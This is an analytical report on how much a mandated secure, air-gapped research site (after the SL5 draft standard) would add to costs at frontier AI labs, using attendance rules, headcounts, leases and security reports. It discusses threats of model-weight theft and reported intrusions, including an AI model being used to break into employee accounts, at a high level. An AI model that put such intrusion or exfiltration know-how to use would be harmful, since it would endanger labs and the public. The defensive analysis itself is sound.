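# What a secure-site mandate would add to the cost of work at frontier AI labs that already work in person

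## What a secure-site mandate is and how its added cost is counted

A secure-site mandate is a rule that staff may do specified AI research only inside designated, physically protected premises. The idea comes from intelligence work, where governments have long confined certain documents and conversations to sealed rooms. Some security researchers now want similar premises for frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These premises cost money to build, and working in them is likely to be slower and less pleasant than working in an ordinary office. But many staff at these labs already work in an office, so for them a mandate would not add the burden of working in person. The added cost depends on what the mandate requires, how many people it covers and what the lab already does.

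### What a spy would want

A thief's obvious target is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which store its abilities. RAND (2024), the US research organization, called them the "crown jewels" of an AI company in its report *Securing AI Model Weights*. It cited estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. A thief who copies the finished weights avoids that cost. He still needs the model's architecture, which he may be able to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). Thiergart (2025) pointed out in a conference talk, *Security*, that he can also strip out the safety training the developer added before release.

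The other target is research secrets, the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), calls them "algorithmic insights". Between 2012 and 2023, about every eight months, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to bring a language model to a fixed level of performance, so a rival who steals the methods can save years. These secrets are also easy to steal, because an insight may be conveyed in a few lines of code, a glimpse of a screen or a chat at a party, whereas a weights file runs to terabytes. The experts consulted for the report rated human routes of this kind as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including the weakest.

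This difference greatly affects cost. Weights can sit on a few guarded servers, and most people who use a model at a lab never need to read them directly. Insights are in the heads, notes and messages of the research staff. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore expect that, at the highest levels of protection, security will conflict with productivity more sharply for insights than for weights. Extending a mandate from weights to research secrets could increase the number of people it covers from a small team to most of the lab's researchers.

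### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 report sorted defenses into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to the attacker each should withstand. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 should stop professionals looking for an easy opportunity, and SL3 should stop organized criminals and insiders as well. SL5, the highest, should hold against a capable state that has made the lab a top priority. That attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 specialists, with skills years ahead of anything public, and can spend years and up to $1 billion on the attack.

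Much of this scale does not involve sealed buildings. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls for SL3 and estimates that a company could put them in place within six to twelve months. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who built a parallel five-level scale for insights, think their level 3 is probably achievable "within recognizable corporate structures". Isolated, shielded facilities and government-standard vetting belong to their levels 4 and 5. So a secure-site mandate concerns the top of the scale, and the labs are still some way below it. Thiergart guessed in May 2025 that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3. That informal estimate is now old, but current best practice still falls short of SL5, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's undated project page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

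### The SL5 draft standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public design for such a site. Six members of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that began work within that institute in March 2025, published it in March 2026 as version 0.1, labeled a preliminary draft. They thank the security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic, among others, for contributions. These contributions do not commit any lab to anything, and the members state that being listed does not mean endorsement.

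The group wants labs to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and wants any lab that chooses it to be able to activate it within six months. The draft therefore concentrates on buildings, chips with new security features and a vetted workforce, which take years to arrange. It leaves the rest to existing government frameworks and future revisions.

The SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) has been slightly revised. An unofficially hosted web copy is dated "March 2026 (updated June 4, 2026)" but is still numbered 0.1. The *Security Architecture Overview* in that copy describes the network and the buildings the same way the March text does. No later revision appears to be public.

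The physical design is based on the SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility), a room or building that meets US government standards for handling classified intelligence. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes a typical SCIF as having thick walls, guards and computers with no outside connection, and visitors leave even their fitness trackers at the door. The task force adopts some of the government's construction rules but replaces government accreditation with approval by the company's own security chief, so the site would not legally be a SCIF.

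The design centers on an air-gapped network where the lab develops, trains and internally runs its most sensitive models. Air-gapped means the network has no connection of any kind to outside networks. Every computer on it, and every point where a person can access it, must be inside a Red Zone, a hardened area with unbroken walls, floor and ceiling and normally no windows. A lab could have several Red Zones, including some in city offices, connected by encrypted lines.

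The network contains Weight Enclaves, which are more isolated than the rest of it and are for systems that handle weights directly. Each enclave stays in one building, and its hardware caps the speed at which data can leave. The cap works because weights are so large. Thiergart and colleagues leave the exact limit to each organization, but at one megabyte per second, for example, transferring a two-terabyte model out would take about 23 days. Researchers can work outside an enclave, on the broader closed network, but they still have to be in a Red Zone.

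The added cost of a mandate will grow roughly with the number of people who have to work inside the secure area. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, told AI Frontiers in April 2025 that the idea of a whole organization working in a SCIF was "very, very far from what's actually being suggested", since most work at a lab needs no direct access to the full weights. The 2026 draft has a broader scope. It places in a Red Zone any system with a network path to protected information, which includes secrets as well as weights. The two positions are compatible if a lab keeps most of its research off the closed network, but then most of its research goes without SL5 protection. Whoever writes a mandate has to decide how much of a lab's work the secure area must cover.

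### Who has proposed such sites, and whether the law requires them

The task force wants labs to have the option of SL5 but does not ask for it to be mandatory. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo wants the US government to build and own SL5 data centers, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, and to run them in partnership with companies. He leaves open whether labs should adopt SL5 measures voluntarily, for a reward or because they are required to. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 sites that only run finished models. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects because they would have limited connectivity and fixed software. Research staff would not work at these sites.

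Others have argued more generally for government responsibility. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that the federal government must stop treating lab security as a private business decision. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would have federal agencies set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards for each. The safeguards at the top level could well include a secure site, but the agencies would decide that.

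The closest existing law is Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which covers models but not workplaces. It calls for developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before wider release. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) notes that the order calls this a "voluntary framework", although De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, argues that in practice the labs comply under pressure. The bills that De Mooy describes deal with transparency, audits, security testing and incident reports. As of late 2026, no known law required a frontier lab to keep its research on a secure site, outside classified government work. Any estimate of a mandate's cost must therefore assume what the rule would require, and the SL5 draft is the best available guess.

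### Four requirements that come apart

A secure-site mandate can impose any of four requirements. It can require staff to do the covered research in a designated building. It can end off-site access, so that no one can log in from home. It can set device and network rules that limit what people may bring into the building and what their machines may connect to inside. And it can require vetting to determine who may enter.

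A lab could adopt any one of these without the others. For example, it could require five days a week in the office but still let everyone work from a laptop in the evening, or vet its whole staff to a high standard without ever asking them to come in. The SL5 draft imposes all four, with its own device rules, code rules and vetting tiers.

Separating the four requirements matters because office attendance satisfies only one of them, so it reduces only that part of the added cost. A researcher who already spends every weekday at her desk downtown has, in effect, met a place-of-work rule, provided the secure site is at or near that desk. Her attendance doesn't make a phone ban or a background check any less burdensome.

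### Gross cost and marginal cost

The baseline is the office attendance, location, device rules and vetting that a lab already has before any mandate. Two different sums then go by the name of "the cost" of a secure site:

- Gross cost = cost under the mandate − cost of fully remote, unrestricted work
- Marginal cost = cost under the mandate − cost under the baseline

A mandate's added cost should be measured against what the lab and its staff already do. Suppose a researcher's round-trip commute takes one hour, her lab expects her in the office four days a week, and a mandate would require five days in the same building. The mandate would add one hour to her weekly commuting. Compared with fully remote work, it would add five hours, but she already spends four of them commuting. Counting all five would overstate the mandate's effect on her week by a factor of five.

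The mandate can also add a lot of travel for someone who already works in an office, if the secure site is farther away. If the round trip took two hours, she would travel ten hours a week instead of four, a marginal cost of six hours.

The baseline should reflect what staff do, which may differ from written policy. If staff at a lab with a three-day rule already come in five days a week, a five-day mandate adds no commuting. The baseline also changes over time. If a lab closes its networks and tightens its vetting for its own reasons, its baseline rises, and a later mandate will appear to add less cost even though work at the lab is no easier than before.

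### Four kinds of cost

The costs come in different units. Staff time is the hours people lose to travel, entry checks and waiting. Pay is the extra money a lab must offer to recruit and keep people who dislike the conditions, or to replace those who leave. Lost research output is work that is done late or never, such as when a specialist can't get clearance or a team can't share its results. Construction covers building or refitting the site. Most of the construction cost is paid once, so an annual estimate has to spread it over the life of the building, while guards and maintenance are paid for every year.

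It is easy to count the same loss twice. If a new site takes an hour a day out of a researcher's working time, that hour can be valued at her salary or by the research she would have done in it, but adding the two counts the hour twice. Similarly, if the lab gives her a raise that makes up for a longer commute, the raise shifts the burden of the commute from her to the lab, so a total for both parties should not include both the raise and the full commute.

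Lost output is the hardest of the four to measure and could be the largest. Researchers at a frontier lab direct very expensive computing, so a slower month of research may cost the company far more than that month's wages.

### Why the air gap needs its own line

Much of the lost output would come from the closed network, which slows work wherever people sit. Under the SL5 draft, data from outside must wait in a separate staging area until it passes screening, and a person may have to review anything the automatic screen flags. Moving the site closer to a researcher's home would reduce her travel but not her wait for a new dataset.

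A lab could also have a secure site without an air gap, with its researchers working in a guarded building with strict entry checks but using the internet all day. It would pay for the building, the guards and the travel, and its research would run at close to its usual speed. An estimate that includes the air gap in "the cost of the site" makes the building look like the expensive part and may lead readers to conclude that a better location would fix the problem.

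The costs of the air gap and the site overlap at one point. A network with no outside connection has no remote login, so an air gap forces people to come to wherever the terminals are. The air gap therefore prevents evening work at home, although this feels like an effect of the site. That lost work should be counted once, under the end of off-site access. Slower handling of data and code belongs on a separate line for the air gap, and the commute and the building belong on a line for the site.

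## How much frontier lab staff already work in person, and where

OpenAI expects most of its staff in the office three days a week, and Anthropic expects staff there at least a quarter of the time. Both rules fall well short of a five-day office week, though many people may come in more often than required. Company rules, job postings and property deals make the baseline fairly clear at these two labs, but it is less clear at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

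### OpenAI's three-day rule

The latest evidence is OpenAI's job posting for a *Research Program Manager*, which was online in late November 2026. The job is in San Francisco, with three office days a week and help with relocation. The program manager will work inside the research teams on matters such as training, evaluations and model launches, so a secure-site mandate would probably cover the role.

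In August 2025, Flex Index, a website that tracks companies' attendance policies, listed OpenAI as requiring attendance from Monday to Wednesday, both in the Bay Area and in other places where it had an office, with Thursday and Friday flexible. OpenAI gave the same schedule in an April 2026 advertisement on Remote First Jobs, which reposts vacancies, and added that it was not considering remote applicants. The November posting gives the number of days but doesn't name them, so teams may now have some choice.

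Some accounts of the rule also include a 45-day deadline for new hires to relocate. Neither Flex Index nor the two postings mention it, so it is safer to treat the deadline as unconfirmed.

If a lab has everyone come in on fixed days, such as Monday, its office must already have a desk for everyone. A mandate that added Thursday and Friday would then add commuting but no desks, as long as the secure site was the same building.

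OpenAI's office attendance rule is stricter for some roles and looser for others. OpenAI's *Senior Workplace Business Partner*, a posting from June 2026, requires five office days a week for a job helping to run the offices. Empllo's *Jobs at OpenAI*, a listing from December 2025, marked one engineering job as "Restricted Remote" and open to people across North America. Neither job is in research, so they are weak evidence of how often researchers come in.

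### Anthropic's 25% minimum

Anthropic's rule is looser. In a job posting that was online in January 2026, the company told applicants that it expected all staff to be in one of its offices at least 25% of the time, and that some roles might need more. Its careers page from November 2026, *Shape how AI meets the world*, gives no percentage. According to the page, most staff are in the Bay Area and "come to the office regularly", which could mean two days a week or five, while some live further away and come in for one week a month.

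One week a month is roughly 25% of working time, so the two descriptions agree. But an average of days in the office doesn't show how much harder a five-day mandate would be for some people than for others. Suppose one researcher lives in Oakland and comes in a little over one day a week on average, while another lives in Denver and flies in for one week a month. The Oakland researcher would have to commute more often. The Denver researcher would have to move, fly in every week or leave the covered work to someone else. She could try to save that work for her week on site, but her colleagues might then wait three weeks for it.

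Anthropic also allows remote work in some policy and research jobs. The company's *Join our team*, a list of vacancies from March 2026, labeled several regional policy jobs "Remote-Friendly (Travel-Required)". The same list offered the AI Safety Fellow position in London, Ontario and San Francisco, or remotely within the United States. The benefits on Anthropic's November careers page include home-office stipends, commuter benefits and relocation support.

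Staff who come in one week a month can also share desks. If a mandate brought them all in every day, Anthropic would need more seats. OpenAI would largely avoid that cost because of its fixed-day rule.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The best-known rules at the next two labs are older and apply to a whole parent company. Google, which owns Google DeepMind, brought most office staff back for about three days a week in April 2022. Meta set a three-day rule in September 2023 for employees assigned to an office. Teams that build the most advanced models may come in more often than these rules require. In February 2025 Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, urged staff working on its Gemini models to come in at least every weekday. His message was a recommendation, so it is weak evidence of how often they then came in. Meta's superintelligence lab may also have its own norms.

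xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has advertised technical jobs in the Bay Area and expected applicants to live nearby or be willing to move. Musk ended most remote work at Twitter in November 2022, soon after he bought it, and xAI took over that company in 2025. Full-time office attendance is therefore a reasonable guess for xAI's researchers, but it is only a guess about their actual week.

None of the five labs is known to publish badge records or other attendance counts, so the marginal cost could be lower or higher than the written rules suggest.

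### Long hours, in the office and at home

Attendance rules are set in days, but a mandate would also affect work on evenings and weekends. The evidence on hours is mostly anecdotal. In his message to the Gemini staff, Brin called 60 hours a week the "sweet spot" for productivity. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025, wrote that before the company launched Codex, its coding tool, he worked until 11 or midnight most nights and through most weekends. Built In, a careers site, describes a sustained pace at Anthropic with sprints before launches, but only in general terms and without giving hours.

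OpenAI's April advertisement offered three prepared meals a day in the office, and its November posting also listed meal delivery credits for eligible staff. These benefits make long days more convenient, but they don't show how many people work such days or where.

It is clearer that staff do some work at home. OpenAI gave staff the option of working from home on Thursdays and Fridays, and Anthropic lets some people spend three weeks out of four away from its offices. Neither arrangement would be practical unless staff could reach at least some work systems remotely. The public evidence does not establish how much research they do remotely, or whether they can reach the most sensitive systems.

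The number of days staff spend in the office is a poor measure of how much of their work happens there. Suppose a researcher works 60 hours a week and spends ten hours in the office on each of three days, so half of her work happens elsewhere. If she came in for ten hours on all five weekdays, she would still do ten hours a week elsewhere. A mandate that ended off-site access would eliminate those ten hours or move them to the site.

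### Headcount and the Bay Area

In January 2026, just over 1,300 of Anthropic's 2,500 employees (52%) were in the Bay Area, according to SFist's *Anthropic Signs Lease For Entire 27-Story Downtown Tower* (2026). These figures cover the whole company, including sales and policy staff, so the share of researchers in the Bay Area could be higher or lower.

The company has since more than doubled in size. Its filing for a stock market listing put headcount at about 5,300 at the end of September 2026, according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If the Bay Area share is still 52%, about 2,750 people work there. There is no recent public count to confirm this, but the November careers page still places most staff in the Bay Area. The address in the filing doesn't show where staff work, because the "principal executive offices" are a mail drop in downtown San Francisco, according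 to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

Leases give a better idea of where the company expects people to work. Anthropic leased an entire 420,000-square-foot tower near its headquarters in San Francisco for 13 years. In July 2026 it leased 113,000 square feet in Seattle, where it already had about 56,000 on a separate short-term lease, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Anthropic expands in Seattle, signs South Lake Union lease*. It also leased 24,000 square feet in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Banker & Tradesman's *Anthropic Inks 24K SF Kendall Square Lease* reported in September 2026 that the Cambridge office would have room for 120 workstations, and that more than 50 employees were then working from a WeWork shared office.

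The Cambridge figures come to 200 square feet per workstation. At the same density, the new San Francisco tower would hold about 2,100 people and the new Seattle space about 565. These are rough estimates, since layouts differ and leased desks may be empty. But they suggest that Anthropic is making room for hundreds of people in Seattle while keeping most of its space in San Francisco.

### London and other research offices

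London is the other city where a mandate could affect several labs at once. In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each had about 200 people there, according to Eastern Eye's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's push to make London their next big base*. Anthropic was planning office space for 800 people, and OpenAI had taken its first permanent London office, with room for more than 500. City AM's *UK chief executives scramble as Anthropic expands London AI hub* put Anthropic's London staff at just over 200.

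Not all of these people do research. Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in the region, described London as one of the company's most important research and commercial hubs outside the United States. OpenAI's London site lead, Phoebe Thacker, called the city a key hub for research. Neither said how many of the London staff were researchers, so 200 should be an upper limit for each lab at the time.

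Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so San Francisco is a poor default for estimating its costs. It has offices in the Knowledge Quarter around King's Cross, the same district as the other labs and Meta. NDTV's *US AI Giants Like Anthropic And OpenAI Are Opening Offices In London* reported in June 2026 that Google was preparing to move some teams into a new 11-story building nearby.

Anthropic's London and Cambridge offices together had roughly 250 people in 2026, about a fifth of the 1,200 employees it had outside the Bay Area in January. The rest worked remotely or in other offices, such as Seattle and New York. A cost estimate that places all of Anthropic's staff in San Francisco would therefore be wrong about where nearly half of them work.

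### Security already in place

Frontier labs already do some of what a mandate would require. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened its security to guard against spying. OpenAI limits some projects to approved staff, who may discuss the work only with each other. Turnstiles control entry to its offices, and certain rooms require a fingerprint scan. Its systems also block internet connections unless someone has approved them. Meta has placed its superintelligence researchers in a closed building in Menlo Park.

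These measures would offset only part of a mandate's added cost. Staff who already scan a fingerprint to enter a room would lose little time to a similar check at a secure site. A network that denies connections by default is only a small step toward an air gap, because approved connections still work.

The physical setting also varies between rooms and cities. OpenAI's April advertisement describes its offices as open-plan, with phone booths and conference rooms, so a tent depends partly on people watching what they say near colleagues. Anthropic's Cambridge staff were working in person too, but they were in a shared building until their own space was ready, a setting very different from a Red Zone.

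### What insiders told Reuters about OpenAI

In November 2026 Reuters published an investigation, based on five people familiar with OpenAI's practices, that makes the company's internal controls look much weaker than its physical entry controls. NDTV republished it as *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. The sources said OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, or "monorepo", where anyone with access could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search that much material.

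OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-hosting service, and Slack, a workplace chat service. Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes where researchers test new models. Employees often changed these tools to suit their work, and OpenAI did not always check the changes for security problems.

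OpenAI disputed how much this access exposes. It told Reuters that much of its most sensitive work is in separate code stores with strict access controls, and that the monorepo contains only part of its code and no model weights. One of the sources confirmed that OpenAI has restricted access to sensitive work. The company also now reviews its internal tools regularly. Elana Widmann, an OpenAI spokesperson, said it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states.

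Both accounts can be true, because the sources described some practices as past ones and OpenAI's reply concerns its present controls. But OpenAI did not deny in its reply that people with access to the monorepo could see a wide range of projects. The separation OpenAI describes is the most important protection for weights, but wide access to code and documents is a serious weakness in protecting research secrets.

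Attacks by outsiders lend the sources some support. In July 2026 three researchers at Hacktron AI, a cybersecurity firm, used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and through them reached internal systems, including the monorepo. OpenAI thanked them and took steps against similar attacks. In 2023 a hacker took details of GPT-4 from OpenAI, though the company said he reached only Slack channels open to all staff. Physical access also carries risks. In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room.

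Anthropic has had similar trouble. In late October 2026, Cathedral Systems, a security startup, claimed that it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic described the exposed data more narrowly, as including some business contacts and basic account records. It is unclear from these accounts how much research the intruders could read.

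Wide access also benefits a lab, so a mandate that restricts it could be expensive. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep an open research culture, partly to attract staff and partly because open discussion can lead to breakthroughs. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a post on X that the leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense. If he is right, researchers work faster because they can see so much of one another's code, and restricting that access would slow them down even if nobody changed buildings.

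OpenAI has already begun some of the security work that a mandate would require. In August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, who leads its effort to secure its internal systems, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on security infrastructure, according to one of the Reuters sources. When Reuters asked for comment, OpenAI announced plans for another internal "security sprint". These efforts raise the baseline for measuring a mandate's added cost. If a rule arrived in 2028, OpenAI might already be much more restricted than Reuters described.

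### How far the labs have an in-person culture

The table compares the known attendance rules with a mandate of five days a week.

| Lab | Office time expected | Date of evidence | Days a week left to fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3 days a week | November 2026 | 2 |
| Anthropic | At least 25%, more in some roles | January 2026 | Up to 3.75 |
| Google DeepMind | About 3 days, under Google's general rule | April 2022 | About 2 |
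| Meta's superintelligence lab | 3 days, under Meta's general rule | September 2023 | 2 |
| xAI | Probably full-time, no confirmed number | Inferred from job postings and Musk's record | Possibly 0 |

OpenAI employees who come in only when required work in person three days a week, so a five-day mandate would add two days. Anthropic employees who do the minimum would have to add almost four. Many staff at both labs probably exceed the minimum, and those who already come in every day would have no days to add, though they would still lose any work they now do from home. Anthropic employees who live in another city and visit one week a month work mostly remotely.

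## Three views of how much a mandate would add

Many frontier lab staff already spend much of their week in an office. A secure-site mandate might add little cost, because staff have already accepted the commute. It might add a lot, because the commute was never the main cost. Or the added cost might depend on how the lab designs the site and how early it prepares. No published estimate of the marginal cost appears to exist. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues come closest, but they describe the costs of each security level in words.

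### The case that the added cost is small

No one appears to have made this case in full, but it follows from the labs' attendance rules and from parts of proposals written to make other points.

Suppose an OpenAI researcher already comes in five days a week, and the company turns her floor into a Red Zone, so her commute stays the same. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues allows for this, giving San Francisco as an example of where a lab could put an office on the closed network. They want a vestibule at every entrance to stop people from slipping in behind someone else. If getting through it and putting away her phone took ten minutes a day, she would lose 50 minutes a week, or about 1.4% of a 60-hour week.

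The labs also seem to think that people work better together. If they are right, extra office days would bring some benefit to weigh against the commuting. But a lab confident of this could already require five days a week, and OpenAI asks most staff for only three. It may value the other two days less than the flexibility staff would give up.

The added cost would be smaller still if few people had to enter the secure site. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, from early 2025, former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage argued that almost all uses of AI, even by the labs' own researchers, don't require direct access to the weights. Sella Nevo made the same point about SCIFs. If a mandate covered only the weights, most researchers could keep working where they do now.

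This case is convincing for a narrow mandate that covers only the place of work, but much weaker for the full SL5 design, which also protects research secrets and closes the network. The researcher in the example would lose 50 minutes a week at the door, and if she also works ten hours at home, the mandate would end that.

### The case that it is large

Brundage also gives the fullest explanation of why strong security burdens an AI company. He thinks the delay it causes matters more than direct costs such as security staff and equipment. If a lab lets fewer employees access the weights, some staff will find it harder to contribute. If it divides information about its models and algorithms into compartments, fewer people will look at each research problem. He also thinks requiring everyone at these companies to hold a clearance isn't viable, because so many important staff are not US citizens.

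He argues more broadly that AI research needs "conversation, access, dynamism" in a way that maintaining a decades-old nuclear weapon system may not. Extreme security could therefore destroy the lead it was meant to protect, which is why he calls its cost "potentially infinite". Working in person does not reduce this harm, because researchers who sit next to each other can still be forbidden to discuss their work.

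The labs inherited much of their openness from universities. Machine-learning scientists have traditionally discussed their research openly, according to the Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express. Suppose two teams hit the same fault in a training run. In an open lab, the first team to fix it posts the solution, and the second is working again that afternoon. If the teams are in separate compartments, the second may spend two weeks finding the same fix. No one would record those two weeks as a security cost, so such losses are hard to count even after they happen.

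Labs are already losing some of this openness. OpenAI, for example, limits access to sensitive work, and the five people who described its practices to Reuters said some employees were increasingly worried about the open approach as AI becomes more capable. The burden a mandate adds includes only the loss of openness that labs still have when it takes effect.

Under the highest level of protection that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. They identify this as a problem because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. The same level bars remote work on protected insights, restricts travel and includes living quarters on site. These conditions would demand much more of staff than working five days a week in an ordinary office.

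Will DePue described the pressure on the labs most bluntly, writing in an X post that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" and that it is "more important to them to move fast than to be secure". He resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, so his knowledge of the company is recent. But he was writing about what leaders will choose on security in general. He did not mention secure sites or indicate how much they would slow research.

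*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report based on interviews with more than 100 specialists, includes a similar argument from another former OpenAI researcher. He thought the company's leaders feared losing the race if they improved security, though he stressed that this was a guess. Harris and Harris want much stronger security, but they expect it to require fundamental changes to the labs' culture, management and operations.

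The best evidence for a large cost is that supporters of strong security tend to concede it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts on AI research, safety, hardware and software security. Those who thought strong security was necessary did not generally dispute its high cost, but disagreed with the others about whether the protection was worth it. However, the experts were judging the whole package of measures and were not asked to subtract what an in-person lab already pays, so their answers are closer to a gross cost than a marginal one.

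Brundage gives the only percentage in this debate, and it is a hypothetical, not a forecast of what a secure site would do. He says a company could not accept a security measure that slowed its research or product development by 50%. He adds that most measures have a smaller effect, although introducing all of them at once would be quite disruptive.

### The case that it depends on design and timing

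Brundage thinks labs should concentrate on protecting weights, because protecting a large share of their algorithmic secrets would probably cost too much. He also wants governments and companies to share the expense of developing better security tools. For example, a government could pay for a well-documented system that lets staff use and fine-tune a model without being able to copy it, and every lab could then adapt the system. He expects some costs to remain but says nobody will know how low they can go without trying.

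RAND's proposal for sites that only run finished models shows how much a site's design matters. Developers could build these sites today with proven technology, but only because the software is fixed and access is limited. A research site has to handle new code and data every day.

The SL5 Task Force is trying to design a site that researchers could work in. Thiergart and colleagues say they held workshops and ran research programs over nine months to find a route to SL5 that accounts for competition and the need to keep innovating quickly. Several of their choices could reduce the cost. Experiments that AI models carry out would run on the broader closed network, so they would avoid the strict code-signing rules of the Weight Enclaves. The construction rules also vary with the threat, so a lab worried mainly about theft of weights and encryption keys would follow a different subset from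 one that also wanted to protect its research secrets and prevent sabotage.

The group's main answer to the timing problem is its goal of letting a lab activate SL5 within six months, once the lab has prepared the slow parts. The lab would pay for buildings, hardware and vetting years ahead, even if it never activated SL5, but its researchers would work under the strictest rules only after activation. If a lab was ready in 2028 and activated in 2030, it would avoid two years of slower research. A legal mandate could remove that benefit by fixing the activation date.

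Waiting might also reduce the number of people affected. Thiergart and colleagues say a primary use for SL5 is a lab that is close to fully automating AI research. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, expected about 2,000 employees at the leading US company to have broad access to its most important recent secrets through 2026. He then expected automation and tighter security to cut that number to 200 during 2027 and about 100 by the end of that year. If the cost per person stayed the same, the drop from 2,000 to 100 would cut the staff cost by 95%. But this is a scenario from April 2025, and each of the remaining 100 might be directing far more research, so delaying any one of them would hold up more work.

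There are good reasons to doubt the six-month goal. Dean reports that respondents to polls at AI security workshops tended to think reaching SL5 would take more than six months and need top-priority government help. Both positions can be right, because the Task Force's six months begin after years of preparation. A lab that skipped that preparation could not expect to meet the goal. Harris and Harris warn that security "can't be bolted on later", since the infrastructure takes years to build.

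The draft also leaves two questions open that could make it more expensive. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private vetting is good enough for SL5 or whether the government would have to be involved. They also don't know whether encrypted long-distance links between Weight Enclaves can withstand a state attacker. If the links can't, staff would have to move large transfers between sites on encrypted physical drives, and training one model across several data centers might become impractical.

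### Preparing before the rules bind

Yonatan Cale, who worked as a developer on an air-gapped network for about six years, supports using such a network to protect more than the weights. He agrees that working on one is annoying but says it is doable, and that labs can do a lot to make it more comfortable.

An air gap may become more of a burden as outside AI tools improve. A developer who relies on Cursor, an AI coding tool, would lose it unless her lab arranged to run it inside the closed network. The lab would need a separate arrangement for each such product, along with the computing power to run them all. Frontier labs have an advantage because they can run their own models inside, though how much this helps depends on how well their tools replace the ones they lose. Cale accepts that productivity would suffer, but thinks the protection is worth it and that starting early would reduce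 the damage.

*Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, addressed to a lab's chief information security officer, proposes preparations that would barely affect researchers at first. A lab could install the extra network cables and leave them unused. With employees' consent, it could also monitor which websites they visit for work, then find a replacement for each one. Wikipedia, for example, can be downloaded. For social media, the lab could give some employees a separate personal computer and find out whether they like it.

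Other measures need testing by the people who will use them. A lab might try a more secure way for researchers to access weights, hear that it is too slow, and let them go back to the old method while the lab builds a better version. Cale also suggests opening a trial office for employees who like working from home.

Cale reasons that the same problem is easier to solve early. Suppose a lab moves to an air-gapped network and finds that people miss working from home. If the threat isn't yet urgent, the lab can allow home working for now and test a secure office near where they live. If the threat is already critical, its security team will be too busy to experiment and will just ban home working. This is a plausible argument from experience, but Cale doesn't measure how much preparation would save. Preparation also takes money and attention, which would be wasted if no mandate came.

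### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about the mandate, such as where the secure site would be. Those who expect a small cost assume a secure floor in the building where staff already work. Dean expected that protecting secrets at the highest level would take "extreme researcher relocation", in which case the fact that staff already come to a San Francisco office would offset very little of the cost.

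A second disagreement is about the work that staff now do at home. A ban on remote access to the closed network would have little effect if they spend their evenings mostly reading public papers, but if they start experiments and fix failed training runs, the lab would have to move that work on site or lose it.

Vetting could matter more than either for some teams. A researcher with a longer commute can still work on the covered project, but one who can't pass the vetting has to leave it. The effect depends on how many people fail or refuse vetting, how long the others wait for it, and whether the lab can replace the specialists it loses.

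The last question is whether rivals face the same rule. When Brundage wrote, he thought no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main area of competition. Suppose a lab has a three-month lead and a mandate halves the speed of its research while its rival continues as before. The lab would lose half a month of its lead every month, so the rival would catch up in six months. If the mandate slowed research by only 5%, the lead would last five years.

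A rule that slowed every lab equally would preserve the lead and remove one reason for researchers to move to a competitor, but every lab would still get less research done. A US rule also could not bind labs in China, so a mandate that treated American companies equally could still put them at a disadvantage to foreign competitors.

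## Where the secure site would be and how far people would travel

Frontier labs already keep most of their researchers far from their largest computers. OpenAI's biggest data center is in Abilene, Texas, about 1,300 miles from its San Francisco offices. A secure-site mandate would force researchers to move there only if OpenAI could no longer trust the network connection between the two. Otherwise, the secure site could be a floor of the present office, which would add at most a few hours of travel a week.

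### Whether researchers must move to the computers

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centers through satellite images and permits, ranked these five as the largest in late November 2026.

| Data center | Place | Company | Estimated computing power supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Memphis, Tennessee | xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 1,246 MW |
| New Carlisle | New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic and Amazon | 1,037 MW |
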